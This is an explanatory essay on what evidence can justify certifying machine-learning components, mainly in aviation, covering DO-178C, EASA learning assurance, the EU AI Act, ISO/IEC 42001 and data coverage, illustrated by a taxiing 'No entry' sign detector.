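# What evidence can justify trust in machine-learning systems

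## How certification works and what changes when behaviour is learned

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. It exists because most people who depend on a complicated machine cannot check it themselves. An airline passenger cannot inspect the program in a flight computer and would learn little from reading it. The passenger relies on an authority, which relies on evidence the manufacturer provides.

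The manufacturer has to supply assurance. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum meant to inform aviation regulators, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define assurance as providing justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service. They use "evidence" to mean something the work left behind, such as a test log or a design document, together with a statement of fact about it that somebody else can verify. A folder of test results becomes evidence only when the manufacturer makes such a statement about it, for example that every test of the braking function passed on the delivered version.

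Process evidence concerns how a team developed a system, and includes plans, reviews, audits and change records. Behavioural evidence concerns what the finished system does, and comes from tests, proofs, trials or use. A good review record gives reason to think that few mistakes survived, but it does not show any of the system's outputs. Tests do, but only for the inputs that were tried. Evidential trust is trust that goes only as far as the evidence about behaviour supports.

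Most certification standards rely mainly on the development process. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, describes the usual approach, in which the manufacturer provides assurance by completing a prescribed process. It also describes a property-based alternative, in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the product itself has a fixed set of properties. With this alternative, it is hard to prove that the chosen properties cover everything the certifier needs to know.

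### DO-178C and its levels

Civil aviation has the most developed version of the process approach. A short binding rule sits at the top. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as a requirement that equipment do its intended job safely in all foreseeable conditions. The next level is guidance, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which offers manufacturers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance and does not have the force of law. The third level consists of industry standards that the authorities accept. The standard for software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Its first edition dates from 1982.

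Engineers begin by listing the aircraft's functions and asking what the worst credible effect would be if each one failed or misbehaved. The severity of that effect determines the safety target, which is the highest acceptable probability of the failure, and the level of rigour required in developing the software involved. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a target of one in a thousand per flight hour for a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the full scale from aviation guidance, in which the strictest target is one in a billion.

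| Worst effect of the failure | Software level | Safety target, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| No effect on safety | E | none |

Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* gives software that moves the rudder as an example of the top of this scale and software that collects maintenance data as an example of the bottom. Each level except E has a list of objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives, and someone other than the programmer had to check 24 of them.

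*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that these objectives imply. At Level D, the argument has two main steps. The first is that the software requirements correctly refine what the wider system needs. The second is that the finished code satisfies those requirements, including under abnormal inputs and on the actual target computer. A second group of objectives covers planning, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. These give reason to believe the facts offered elsewhere about what the code does, but add no such facts themselves. Higher levels add a more detailed layer of requirements, a documented software architecture and more independent checking.

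Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons why meeting the objectives should be enough, but mostly found none. At many points they could write only that satisfying the listed objectives suffices for the level. The standard rests more on decades of use and agreement among specialists than on stated reasoning. That has worked well enough for conventional software, but when the technology changes, nobody can check whether an unwritten reason still holds.

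Throughout this process, as Durand and colleagues explain, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results of those tests. They must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Tracing forward shows that nothing is missing, while tracing backward shows that there is no extra code, which could do something nobody intended.

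Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The least strict measure counts the statements that ran. A stricter one checks that every decision has come out both true and false. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if an alarm sounds when the system is switched on and has confirmed a sign, three tests are enough: on with a confirmed sign, on without one, and off with one. NASA's software engineering handbook calls for full modified condition/decision coverage in safety-critical code. Since the tests come from the requirements, a line that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

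### Why hardware gets a number and software a level

The table lists Level A in the same row as a failure rate of one in a billion because the same severity of failure determines both. Nobody has shown that Level A software fails at that rate.

Identical hardware parts wear out at different times, and engineers who observe enough of them can state a failure rate. Software does not wear out. When it misbehaves, somebody made a mistake in the requirements or the code, and every copy has contained that mistake from the first day. Pai notes that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors, with effort in proportion to severity. Safety engineers also conventionally leave software errors out of fault trees, the diagrams they use to work out how component failures combine into a failure of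 the whole system.

So the numerical target applies to the whole function, but engineers use calculations to check only the hardware against it and rely on disciplined work for the software. This assumes that disciplined work can bring a program close to correct.

### A detector for "no entry" signs

Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis with a forward-facing camera. A neural network checks each image for "No entry" signs, which mark parts of the airport the aircraft must not enter. A simple counting rule confirms a detection once enough images in a short run contain a sign, and a controller then alerts the crew. The controller could also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function aside. A missed alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots are supposed to be watching for signs themselves.

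That classification depends on what the network is used for rather than on the network itself. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers a closely related system in three roles. The system needs Level D if it only shows signs to a pilot, Level C if it warns of hazards or brakes automatically, and Level B or A, depending on the aircraft, if it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

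The network is a learned model, a function whose parameters are set by training on data rather than by a programmer. Engineers collect images and label each one with the correct answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, mostly numbers called weights, until its answers on these training images agree closely with the labels. The engineers use a second set of images, the validation data, to choose among settings. They use a third, the held-out test set, only to measure the finished network's performance.

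Developers hold back some data as a test set because a network can do well on the images it was trained on by relying on irrelevant features, such as the grass behind the signs at one airport. The test set is used to assess generalisation, which Agogino and colleagues describe as the capacity to perform as required on inputs from the operating domain that did not appear in development. Nobody can measure this directly, since it concerns all the images the camera might record. The test set is a fair substitute for them only if its images are independent of the training images and come from the same distribution as those the camera records in use.

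The operating domain is the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Dmitriev and colleagues specified theirs through requirements on the data: images from three named American airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day, at distances from 10 to 16 metres, and with limits on the camera's height and sideways offset. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in the training and test data. It can happen when an aircraft leaves the domain, for instance by landing at a fourth airport. It can also happen inside the domain, for instance if fog was rare in the data and the winter is foggy. Performance usually falls when the inputs shift, and the network's output may show no sign of it.

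### Where the chain breaks

An engineer cannot trace the requirement "detect a 'no entry' sign in rain" to a line of code. The program that runs the network multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it would do the same for a network that recognised cats. The two networks differ in their weights, but the engineer cannot trace the requirement to particular weights either. Durand and colleagues point out that networks often have millions of parameters and that different subsets matter for different images. An engineer can derive a constant in a conventional controller from physics or from a requirement, whereas training sets a network's weights to values that reduce the error on the training data. The layers between input and output build intermediate descriptions of the image that people mostly cannot read.

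Tracing the implementation back to its requirements also fails, which is arguably the more serious loss. In conventional code, an unintended function must be in particular lines, so a reviewer who finds a line with no corresponding requirement has reason to suspect one. In a network, an unintended behaviour, such as reacting to the grass, is spread over the same weights that produce the intended behaviour. Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent such behaviour.

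The requirements themselves also change when behaviour is learned. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway. No text can define every way a runway may look through every sensor in every light, so developers supply images instead, possibly millions of them. Agogino and colleagues say that data can count as instances of the requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues go further and treat their data sets as the high-level requirements. Someone must still write down what the detector is for and where it will work, but the examples now supply much of the detail, and they specify the right answer only for the images in the collection. A wrong label is therefore a wrong requirement, and no reviewer can check a million labels for consistency.

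Tracing fails more badly for some inputs than for others. Agogino and colleagues consider it easy to connect inputs to the stated domain when a model takes a few physical quantities, such as airspeed, altitude and air temperature. Making that connection is hard for images. They also describe research that looks for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to features a requirement could mention, which might make tracing partly possible again.

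Structural coverage loses the most value as evidence when behaviour is learned. The program that evaluates the network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph of a hangar wall with no signs on it would produce a nearly complete coverage report. Coverage is more informative for conventional software because the branches of the code roughly correspond to the different things the program can do, whereas in a network those distinctions are encoded in the learned weights. Coverage analysis can still help find mistakes in the surrounding program, such as in the counting rule, but it provides almost no evidence that the network recognises signs.

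Engineers disagree about how much of this needs to be fixed. Vidot and colleagues expect that, for highly critical functions, authorities may ask for explanations of how a network reaches its outputs. Durand and colleagues would treat the network as a black box and judge it by its performance over the whole operating domain, much as engineers qualify hardware. Their approach avoids the research problem of explaining networks, which may not be solved soon. But it relies almost entirely on behavioural evidence, so engineers must use the test data and the description of the domain for everything they once used tracing for, including finding behaviour that nobody thought to test.

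### The failure probability of a deterministic network

Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, which is a fair description of training but not of the trained network. Training depends on a sample of data and often on random starting values. Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, the same image always produces the same output, so a network that misses a sign in one image will miss it again in an identical image.

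It may then seem odd to speak of a failure probability at all. Pai locates the randomness in the inputs. Let P(x) be the probability that image x turns up in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x),

with the sum running over all possible images. The network determines e. The world determines P(x).

Suppose that a detector misses every sign with a low sun behind it and reads all others correctly. Its failure probability is 0.02 at an airport where 2 in 100 signs appear that way. The same detector has a failure probability of 0.10 at an airport where the taxiways run east to west and 10 in 100 signs appear that way. A learned model's failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs, and it stays valid only while that distribution holds.

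One could write the same sum for a conventional program, but engineers treat a known error there as a defect and remove it. A learned model approximates an unknown function from a finite sample, so some errors will remain however careful the team was, and the sensible question is how often they will occur. Pai therefore departs from convention by including the network's failure probability in the fault tree, and expects regulators to require both a development level and a numerical target for such components. In mid-2025 the joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE had not yet published its standard on the subject.

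### Questions to ask of any evidence

Evidence about such a system often supports a narrower claim than its presentation suggests. A score on the held-out test set supports a claim about performance on single images, but the crew's safety depends on whether an alert sounds in time, which also involves the camera, the counting rule and the pilots. An audit of the labelling supports a claim about the data, and only indirectly one about the network.

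The evidence supports that claim only if certain assumptions hold. For the test score, the labels must be correct, the test images must not have leaked into training, and the mix of airports, weather and light must resemble what the aircraft will meet. Some of these assumptions can be checked before certification, but the last can fail years afterwards.

A test score measures only the version of the network that was tested. Engineers often alter a network after training to fit it onto an aircraft's computer, for example by pruning parts that seem unused, and Agogino and colleagues want its performance verified again in that form. If the manufacturer later retrains the detector on images gathered in service, its weights change and it computes a new function. The manufacturer then has to test it again or give a reason why the earlier result still applies.

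## Evidence about how the system was built

Certifiers look at how a system was built partly because measuring how often it fails would take too long. Where a failure could destroy an aircraft, the target is one failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to accumulate that many hours, and no test programme comes near that total. But an inspector can find out within a week whether somebody independent reviewed the requirements, what the reviewer found and whether the team fixed it.

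Disciplined work also removes errors, and each separate check can catch some that the others missed. To take invented numbers, if a program contains 100 errors, a review catches 70 of them, and testing catches 70 percent of the rest, nine remain. This calculation assumes that testing finds the errors the reviewers missed as easily as any others. Even so, the same reasoning is behind asking for more checks, by more independent people, as the consequences of failure get worse.

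Airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178C and its earlier editions since the 1980s, and coding mistakes have caused very few accidents. In *Software For Dependable Systems*, a talk to an American government forum, Rushby (2008) accepted that some fields have a good safety record but doubted that anyone knew why. Certification may explain it, but so may conservative design, a strong safety culture and long experience. He thought outsourcing, bought-in components and complacency were changing the last three.

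He also described a case in which the safeguards failed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found some fuel tanks critically low and landed at Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel-monitoring computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the one selected could no longer send any data. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

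Rushby attributed only 3 percent of software failures to coding bugs. He attributed most to poorly understood requirements and to unexpected interactions between parts of a system or with its surroundings. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, for example, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor on each plane. The function was doing what its designers had specified. A disciplined process is better at checking code against requirements than at finding out whether the requirements are right. This weakness matters more for a learned model, because so much of its specification is in data that nobody has examined in full.

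### Why a good process may not be evidence

A National Research Council committee that included Rushby had already made the general objection in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which compares software with factory production. A factory that makes bolts can test a sample, infer that its machines are working well, and conclude that the untested bolts are sound too, because the bolts are all alike. A software team rarely makes the same thing twice, so its success with one program is little evidence about the next. The committee agreed that better processes can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It warned that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

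The committee proposed that certification should rest on explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A developer would state which properties the system has, how dependably it has them and what the claim assumes about the system's surroundings. For the "No entry" sign detector, a claim might be that the crew gets an alert in time for at least 99 signs in 100, at the listed airports, provided the camera lens is clean. The developer would then write a "dependability case", an early form of what engineers now call an assurance case, arguing that the claim follows from the system's properties and those assumptions. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to construct. The committee also asked for expertise because developers could use any methods they liked, and so would need to know when they could safely depart from normal practice.

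The National Research Council committee still considered a rigorous process essential for preserving the chain of evidence, and said that without one nobody should believe the evidence a developer produces. For example, someone has to show that the deployed software is the same software the team analysed and tested.

The report's position is a little stronger than its reasons support. A weak correlation is still some evidence, and the report acknowledges that following a process contributes to the case. Poor process is also stronger evidence than good process. If a team keeps no record of which version it tested, an inspector has good reason to distrust the product, whereas immaculate records justify only a modest increase in confidence.

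The alternative is also harder to apply to a learned model than to the programs the committee had in mind. The committee considered testing insufficient and expected analysis, including formal proofs of code, to cover what tests could not. Engineers can prove much less about a large network, so a dependability case for one has to rely more on tests than the committee thought wise.

In his talk, Rushby also complained that standards usually list the evidence a developer must produce but leave out the claim it should support and the argument connecting the two. He asked whether the strictest kind of structural coverage is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. Holloway and Graydon found the same gap in DO-178C. The gap matters more for a neural network, because structural coverage means little there and an engineer who does not know what the measure was for cannot choose a replacement.

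### Reliable processes and stated reasons

Philosophers have a version of this dispute. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), holds roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics. Evidentialism, which Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defended in *Evidentialism* (1985), holds that justification depends on how well the belief fits the person's evidence.

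In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher may justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can inspect each step. They list four kinds of grounds for calling it reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. The idea extends readily to neural networks, which are opaque for similar reasons.

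Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism gives less support to process evidence than its name suggests. The process that must be reliable is the running program, and two of their four grounds for judging it reliable consist largely of checks on what it does. A certifier who relies on development records is trusting a different process, the team's way of working, to produce reliable programs.

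An old objection to reliabilism, the generality problem, applies to that second step. Any event belongs to many types of process. The sign detector is a product of DO-178C development, of one company's engineering department, and of training a network on airport photographs. Each type has its own success rate, and nothing in the theory determines which rate counts. The committee described the practical form of this problem when it remarked that software teams rarely make the same thing twice.

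A certifier also has to convince other people. Under reliabilism, someone can be justified in a belief without being able to say why, which is reasonable for ordinary perception, such as seeing a tree. But an authority that approves an aircraft must give reasons that the manufacturer, the airlines and perhaps a court can examine. Even if it trusts a process, it needs evidence that the process is reliable, and the training of safety-critical networks does not yet have much of a track record.

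### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by extending the process to cover learning, and it calls the result learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote EASA's definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Learning assurance consists of planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be robust.

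Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, making a W. For the sign detector, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The team writes requirements for the taxiing function and assigns some of them to the "machine learning constituent", meaning the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. These include the operating domain and the highest acceptable rate of missed signs.
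2. It collects and labels images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and checks them against written requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling.
3. It trains the network, recording the data, settings and software behind each version so that an auditor can trace any version to its origins.
4. It measures the trained network on independent data and puts a quantified bound on how much worse it could do on inputs it has not seen.
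5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. It joins the network to the camera, the counting rule and the alert, and verifies the whole against the requirements from the first step.

Much of this process produces evidence about the system's behaviour. The fourth step is a performance test with an added, demanding statistical requirement, and the fifth compares two versions of the same function. The process itself sets the order of the work and provides the records.

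EASA lets developers avoid relying on the training process. Developers who want credit for a training environment that dependably produces good models must qualify it, meaning show that its tools are fit to be relied on. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would rather developers rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its unverified output in safety-related work, but may not if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. On this view, process evidence is meant to cover what nobody can check directly afterwards.

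The agency has said it will at first consider the approach only for models trained in advance on labelled examples, and not for any at software levels A or B.

### The rules and the standard in 2026

EASA began turning this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The specifications are generic, and a second proposal was to write them into the rules for each part of aviation during 2026. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists regulations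 on subjects ranging from aircraft design to air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling.

EASA's list of its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026 did not include the second proposal. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. EASA's guidance is further along than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may not be present.

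The industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is also late. The two bodies' joint committee has existed since 2019. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and gave June 2027 as the target for the document on use cases. The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C.

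The slides state that a deployed model is software and so is either correct or incorrect, as in the DO-178C tradition. They also state that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at a threshold with some accepted error. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a detector that misses one sign in 100 when two misses are allowed is correct only by the second standard.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has its own reservation, which is the National Research Council's objection in a new setting. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that will actually fly. It expects applicants to set requirements for, and give evidence of, six characteristics of the trained model:

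- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

The FAA has already agreed with one company, Collins Aerospace, on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The company, where Cofer works, chose a Level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Its submission described the operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for the trained model. The FAA approved this means of compliance, which settles what evidence is sufficient for this function but not what evidence the stricter levels would require.

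### A route through the existing standard

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that Level D needs no new standard. It goes through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a network that does not change in service. The argument relies mainly on placing training outside the software process. Systems engineers train the network and hand it to programmers as a finished design. The network's arithmetic and weights therefore count as low-level requirements, the detailed layer from which programmers write code.

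Nobody can trace those weights to a function a person would recognise, which would rule out compliance at Level C. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the problem does not arise there, and it has none for structural coverage either. Its remaining objectives cover ordinary written requirements, tests of those requirements, and supporting work such as planning and version control, all of which a team can do for a network much as for any program.

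They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits for data that alter a program's behaviour. They rejected this because the standard would then require verifying all the behaviour that the file produces, which is practical for a small table of settings but not for millions of weights.

The argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it succeeds because Level D requires so little evidence about how a program works internally. A team could meet the objectives with a detector that had learned to react to the grass, unless tests of the written requirements happened to expose this. Collins gave the FAA more evidence than the objectives require, including an account of the training data, which suggests that formal compliance would not have been enough even for a minor function.

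### Appraising the developer instead of the product

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, an attempt to regulate medical software by relying more on evidence about the developer's process. Developers wanted to update their products every few weeks, but the usual review of each device took months. The FDA proposed to appraise the company first, for excellence in patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. A company that did well could then release lower-risk software after a shorter review or none, and would report on how the software performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche, Samsung and Verily.

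In September 2022 the FDA published its findings and ended the pilot. It had concluded that it could not run such a programme under existing law, which requires it to judge the safety and effectiveness of devices. The law had also limited the pilot to certain new kinds of device, and the volunteers offered few suitable ones.

The Pre-Cert pilot never gathered enough products to find out whether companies with high marks make safer software. It therefore can't settle whether appraising developers works, though it is sometimes cited as proof that it doesn't. The National Research Council had doubted that high marks and safer software were correlated, and the correlation remains unmeasured.

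### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires process evidence on a much larger scale. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and run a quality management system. They must demonstrate all this through a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

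An outside examiner, called a notified body, usually assesses the safety components of other regulated products. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for machinery. A manufacturer can submit a sample for examination and then vouch for its own production, have each unit examined, or have the notified body assess its whole quality system. The notified body can also inspect the data sets and the model, ask for further evidence, and require retraining. The law therefore gives notified bodies access to behavioural evidence, but Locherer and colleagues find that they lack an accepted, systematic method for assessing AI like the one they have for conventional software.

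The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that cites the Commission's help desk, the dates are now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard formally recognised under the Act) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

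Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, attacked the draft Act for demanding a great deal of documentation and no testable level of quality. Because nobody can predict analytically what a large network will learn, they argue, its quality can only be measured, on random samples from the setting where people will use it. They ask for three things:

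1. A definition of the application domain precise enough to sample from. Since nobody can write down a formula for all possible airport photographs, this takes the form of instructions for obtaining one at random: which airports, which hours, which camera, at what height.
2. Minimum performance requirements, which should come from the analysis of risks. If a missed sign is dangerous, that analysis sets the highest acceptable rate of misses.
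3. A test of those requirements on samples drawn independently according to the instructions.

The final Act partly answers them by requiring testing before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. But providers choose the thresholds, and the Act does not require them to draw test cases at random. Under the Act, data sets should be "sufficiently representative", a phrase Nessler and colleagues call meaningless for test data unless the data are randomly sampled from a defined distribution after training.

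Nessler and colleagues say that the drafters of the Act and its standards considered real guarantees of function unrealistic and too complex. The three concede that the effort is large and often unavoidable. They allow some shortcuts, such as synthetic samples or extra samples from critical situations, if a mathematical argument supports them in the particular case. One of them, Doms, works for TÜV Austria, a company that certifies AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in testing.

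The reply holds for some systems. Random sampling cannot confirm extremely low failure rates, and it is hard to specify how to draw typical cases for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. The reply is much less convincing for a tool that reads X-rays at one kind of clinic or sorts applications for one kind of job. If people can agree on what counts as an error, a few thousand cases can show whether such a tool is wrong once in 20 times or once in 100. The Act could have required either sampling or a stated reason why it was not feasible.

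### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies increasingly advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It follows the pattern of older standards for quality and information security. The standard requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, control how it develops or uses AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body then audits these arrangements and checks periodically that they are still in place.

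The certificate means that auditors found the management system met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit, within a stated scope that may be a single department or service. The organisation may leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies the omission in writing. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's sign detector missed one sign in 1,000 and the other's missed one in five, as long as each company had assessed the risk and followed its procedures.

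The rules for certification bodies reflect this difference. Bodies that certify management systems must forbid their clients from putting the mark on a product or its packaging, since buyers might think the product itself had been assessed. The certificate also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, for which the European standards bodies are writing their own quality-management standard. A buyer can reasonably infer that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and that records exist, but would have to ask for those records to learn how well the detector works.

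### What only the records can show

Nessler and colleagues rely almost entirely on the statistical test, but the test is valid only if no information about the test samples reaches the training, either through related data or through what the engineers remember when they design the network. A network that has memorised the test images can score as well as one that has learned to recognise signs, and an examiner who has only the network and those images cannot reliably tell the two apart. A log showing that nobody opened the test images until the weights were final would help, as would a contract under which an outside laboratory photographed the signs after that point. Nessler and colleagues prefer fresh samples because, they argue, nobody could ever rule out that some information about a fixed set of certification images had leaked into training.

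Records also show how many versions a team tried. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the detector on the same 200 signs and submits the one that misses the fewest. If each version misses 5 percent of signs in the long run and their errors on the test are independent, the versions will miss ten signs on average, but the best will more likely than not miss five or fewer. Its measured miss rate would then be 2.5 percent or less. The test report for that version would be accurate, but the certifier would need a record of the other 19 to know to discount the result or ask for a new test.

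Finally, somebody has to check that the network on the aircraft is the one that was tested. A manufacturer can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights file, store it with the test results, and compare it with the fingerprint of the installed file. If engineers compressed or retrained the network after the test, the fingerprints will differ.

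## Evidence about the data: coverage and representativeness

An access log can show that nobody opened the test images early, but not whether every image was taken on a sunny afternoon. Certifiers therefore also ask whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will be used.

Coverage matters for two reasons. First, the training images supply much of the network's specification, so a set with no night images leaves the network's behaviour at night unspecified. Second, the test images limit what can be concluded from any later result. A detector that finds 99 percent of the signs in a daytime test set may find nearly all signs or hardly any after dark, and a million more daytime images would not help determine which.

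### What makes a data set good

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that appear in the data at least once. If the operating domain lists clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and the images include all but snow, they cover 75 percent of the weather conditions. Completeness is coverage judged against a stated criterion. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) quotes the definition expected in the draft aviation standard ED-324: the extent to which a data set covers the operating domain "according to the specified criteria". *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson et al., 2020) gives a medical example. If UK hospitals use four models of MRI machine, the training set should contain scans from all four, which an inspector can easily check.

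Representativeness is how closely the frequencies in a data set match those met in use. The draft standard defines it more narrowly, requiring that the data span the full range of every parameter and that each parameter follow the distribution the developer specified. Data can meet this definition and still mislead. Suppose 10 percent of taxi trips take place at night and 10 percent in rain. A data set with the same percentages of night and rain images matches both figures even if it contains no images of rainy nights.

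Balance means having enough examples of each group that matters, however rare the group is. Picardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrians pushing bicycles. The data needs enough images of them because they have led to failures before. Label accuracy is how closely the recorded answers match the truth. Independence means that the test images share nothing with the training images that would give the network an unfair advantage. For example, a test image should not show the same sign as a training image filmed a second earlier.

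### Turning the domain into parameters

Engineers can measure coverage only after they have described the operating domain as parameters with ranges. Cappi and colleagues did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They described the aircraft's position with three parameters, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, and its attitude with yaw, pitch and roll. From these they could calculate where the runway would appear in the image. Weather is harder to describe this way because the network receives only pixels. Engineers may have to define "mist" as ranges of contrast and brightness and then justify that choice.

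Labelling enough real landing footage would have cost too much, so the team generated images with Google Earth Studio. Because the tool could not produce bad weather or realistic nights, they then restricted the domain to clear daylight, and could lift that limit only after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second source. Narrowing a domain is legitimate if something keeps the system switched off outside it, but it means that a coverage figure can rise because the developer has removed the difficult conditions from the domain.

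### Counting combinations

Suppose the domain of the "No entry" sign detector has eight parameters: airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height, sideways offset, wear on the sign and wetness of the ground. If engineers split each into five values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 full combinations, far more than a team could photograph.

Software testers have long had this problem and usually settle for covering smaller combinations, such as pairs. Eight parameters with five values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 700 in all. A single image covers 28 of the 700, one for each pair of parameters. Covering all 700 takes at least 25 images, because each image shows only one of the 25 combinations for any given pair. The true minimum is somewhat higher, since 25 images are enough for at most six five-valued parameters.

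*TestifAI* (2026) states the method's assumption that most failures come from interactions among only a few factors. This is plausible for a program whose branches each test two or three conditions, but less safe for a learned model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults appear the first time the right combination of inputs occurs, whereas a model learns from repetition. One image of a worn sign in snow counts as covering that pair, but the network may learn nothing from it. The image is nearly as weak for testing, because a network that reads one worn sign in snow correctly may fail on the next.

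The same data set can score 100 percent on one coverage measure and almost zero on another. Five well-chosen images can show every value of every parameter once, which is 100 percent coverage of single values, but they cover at most 20 percent of the pairs of values and about 0.001 percent of the combinations of all the parameters.

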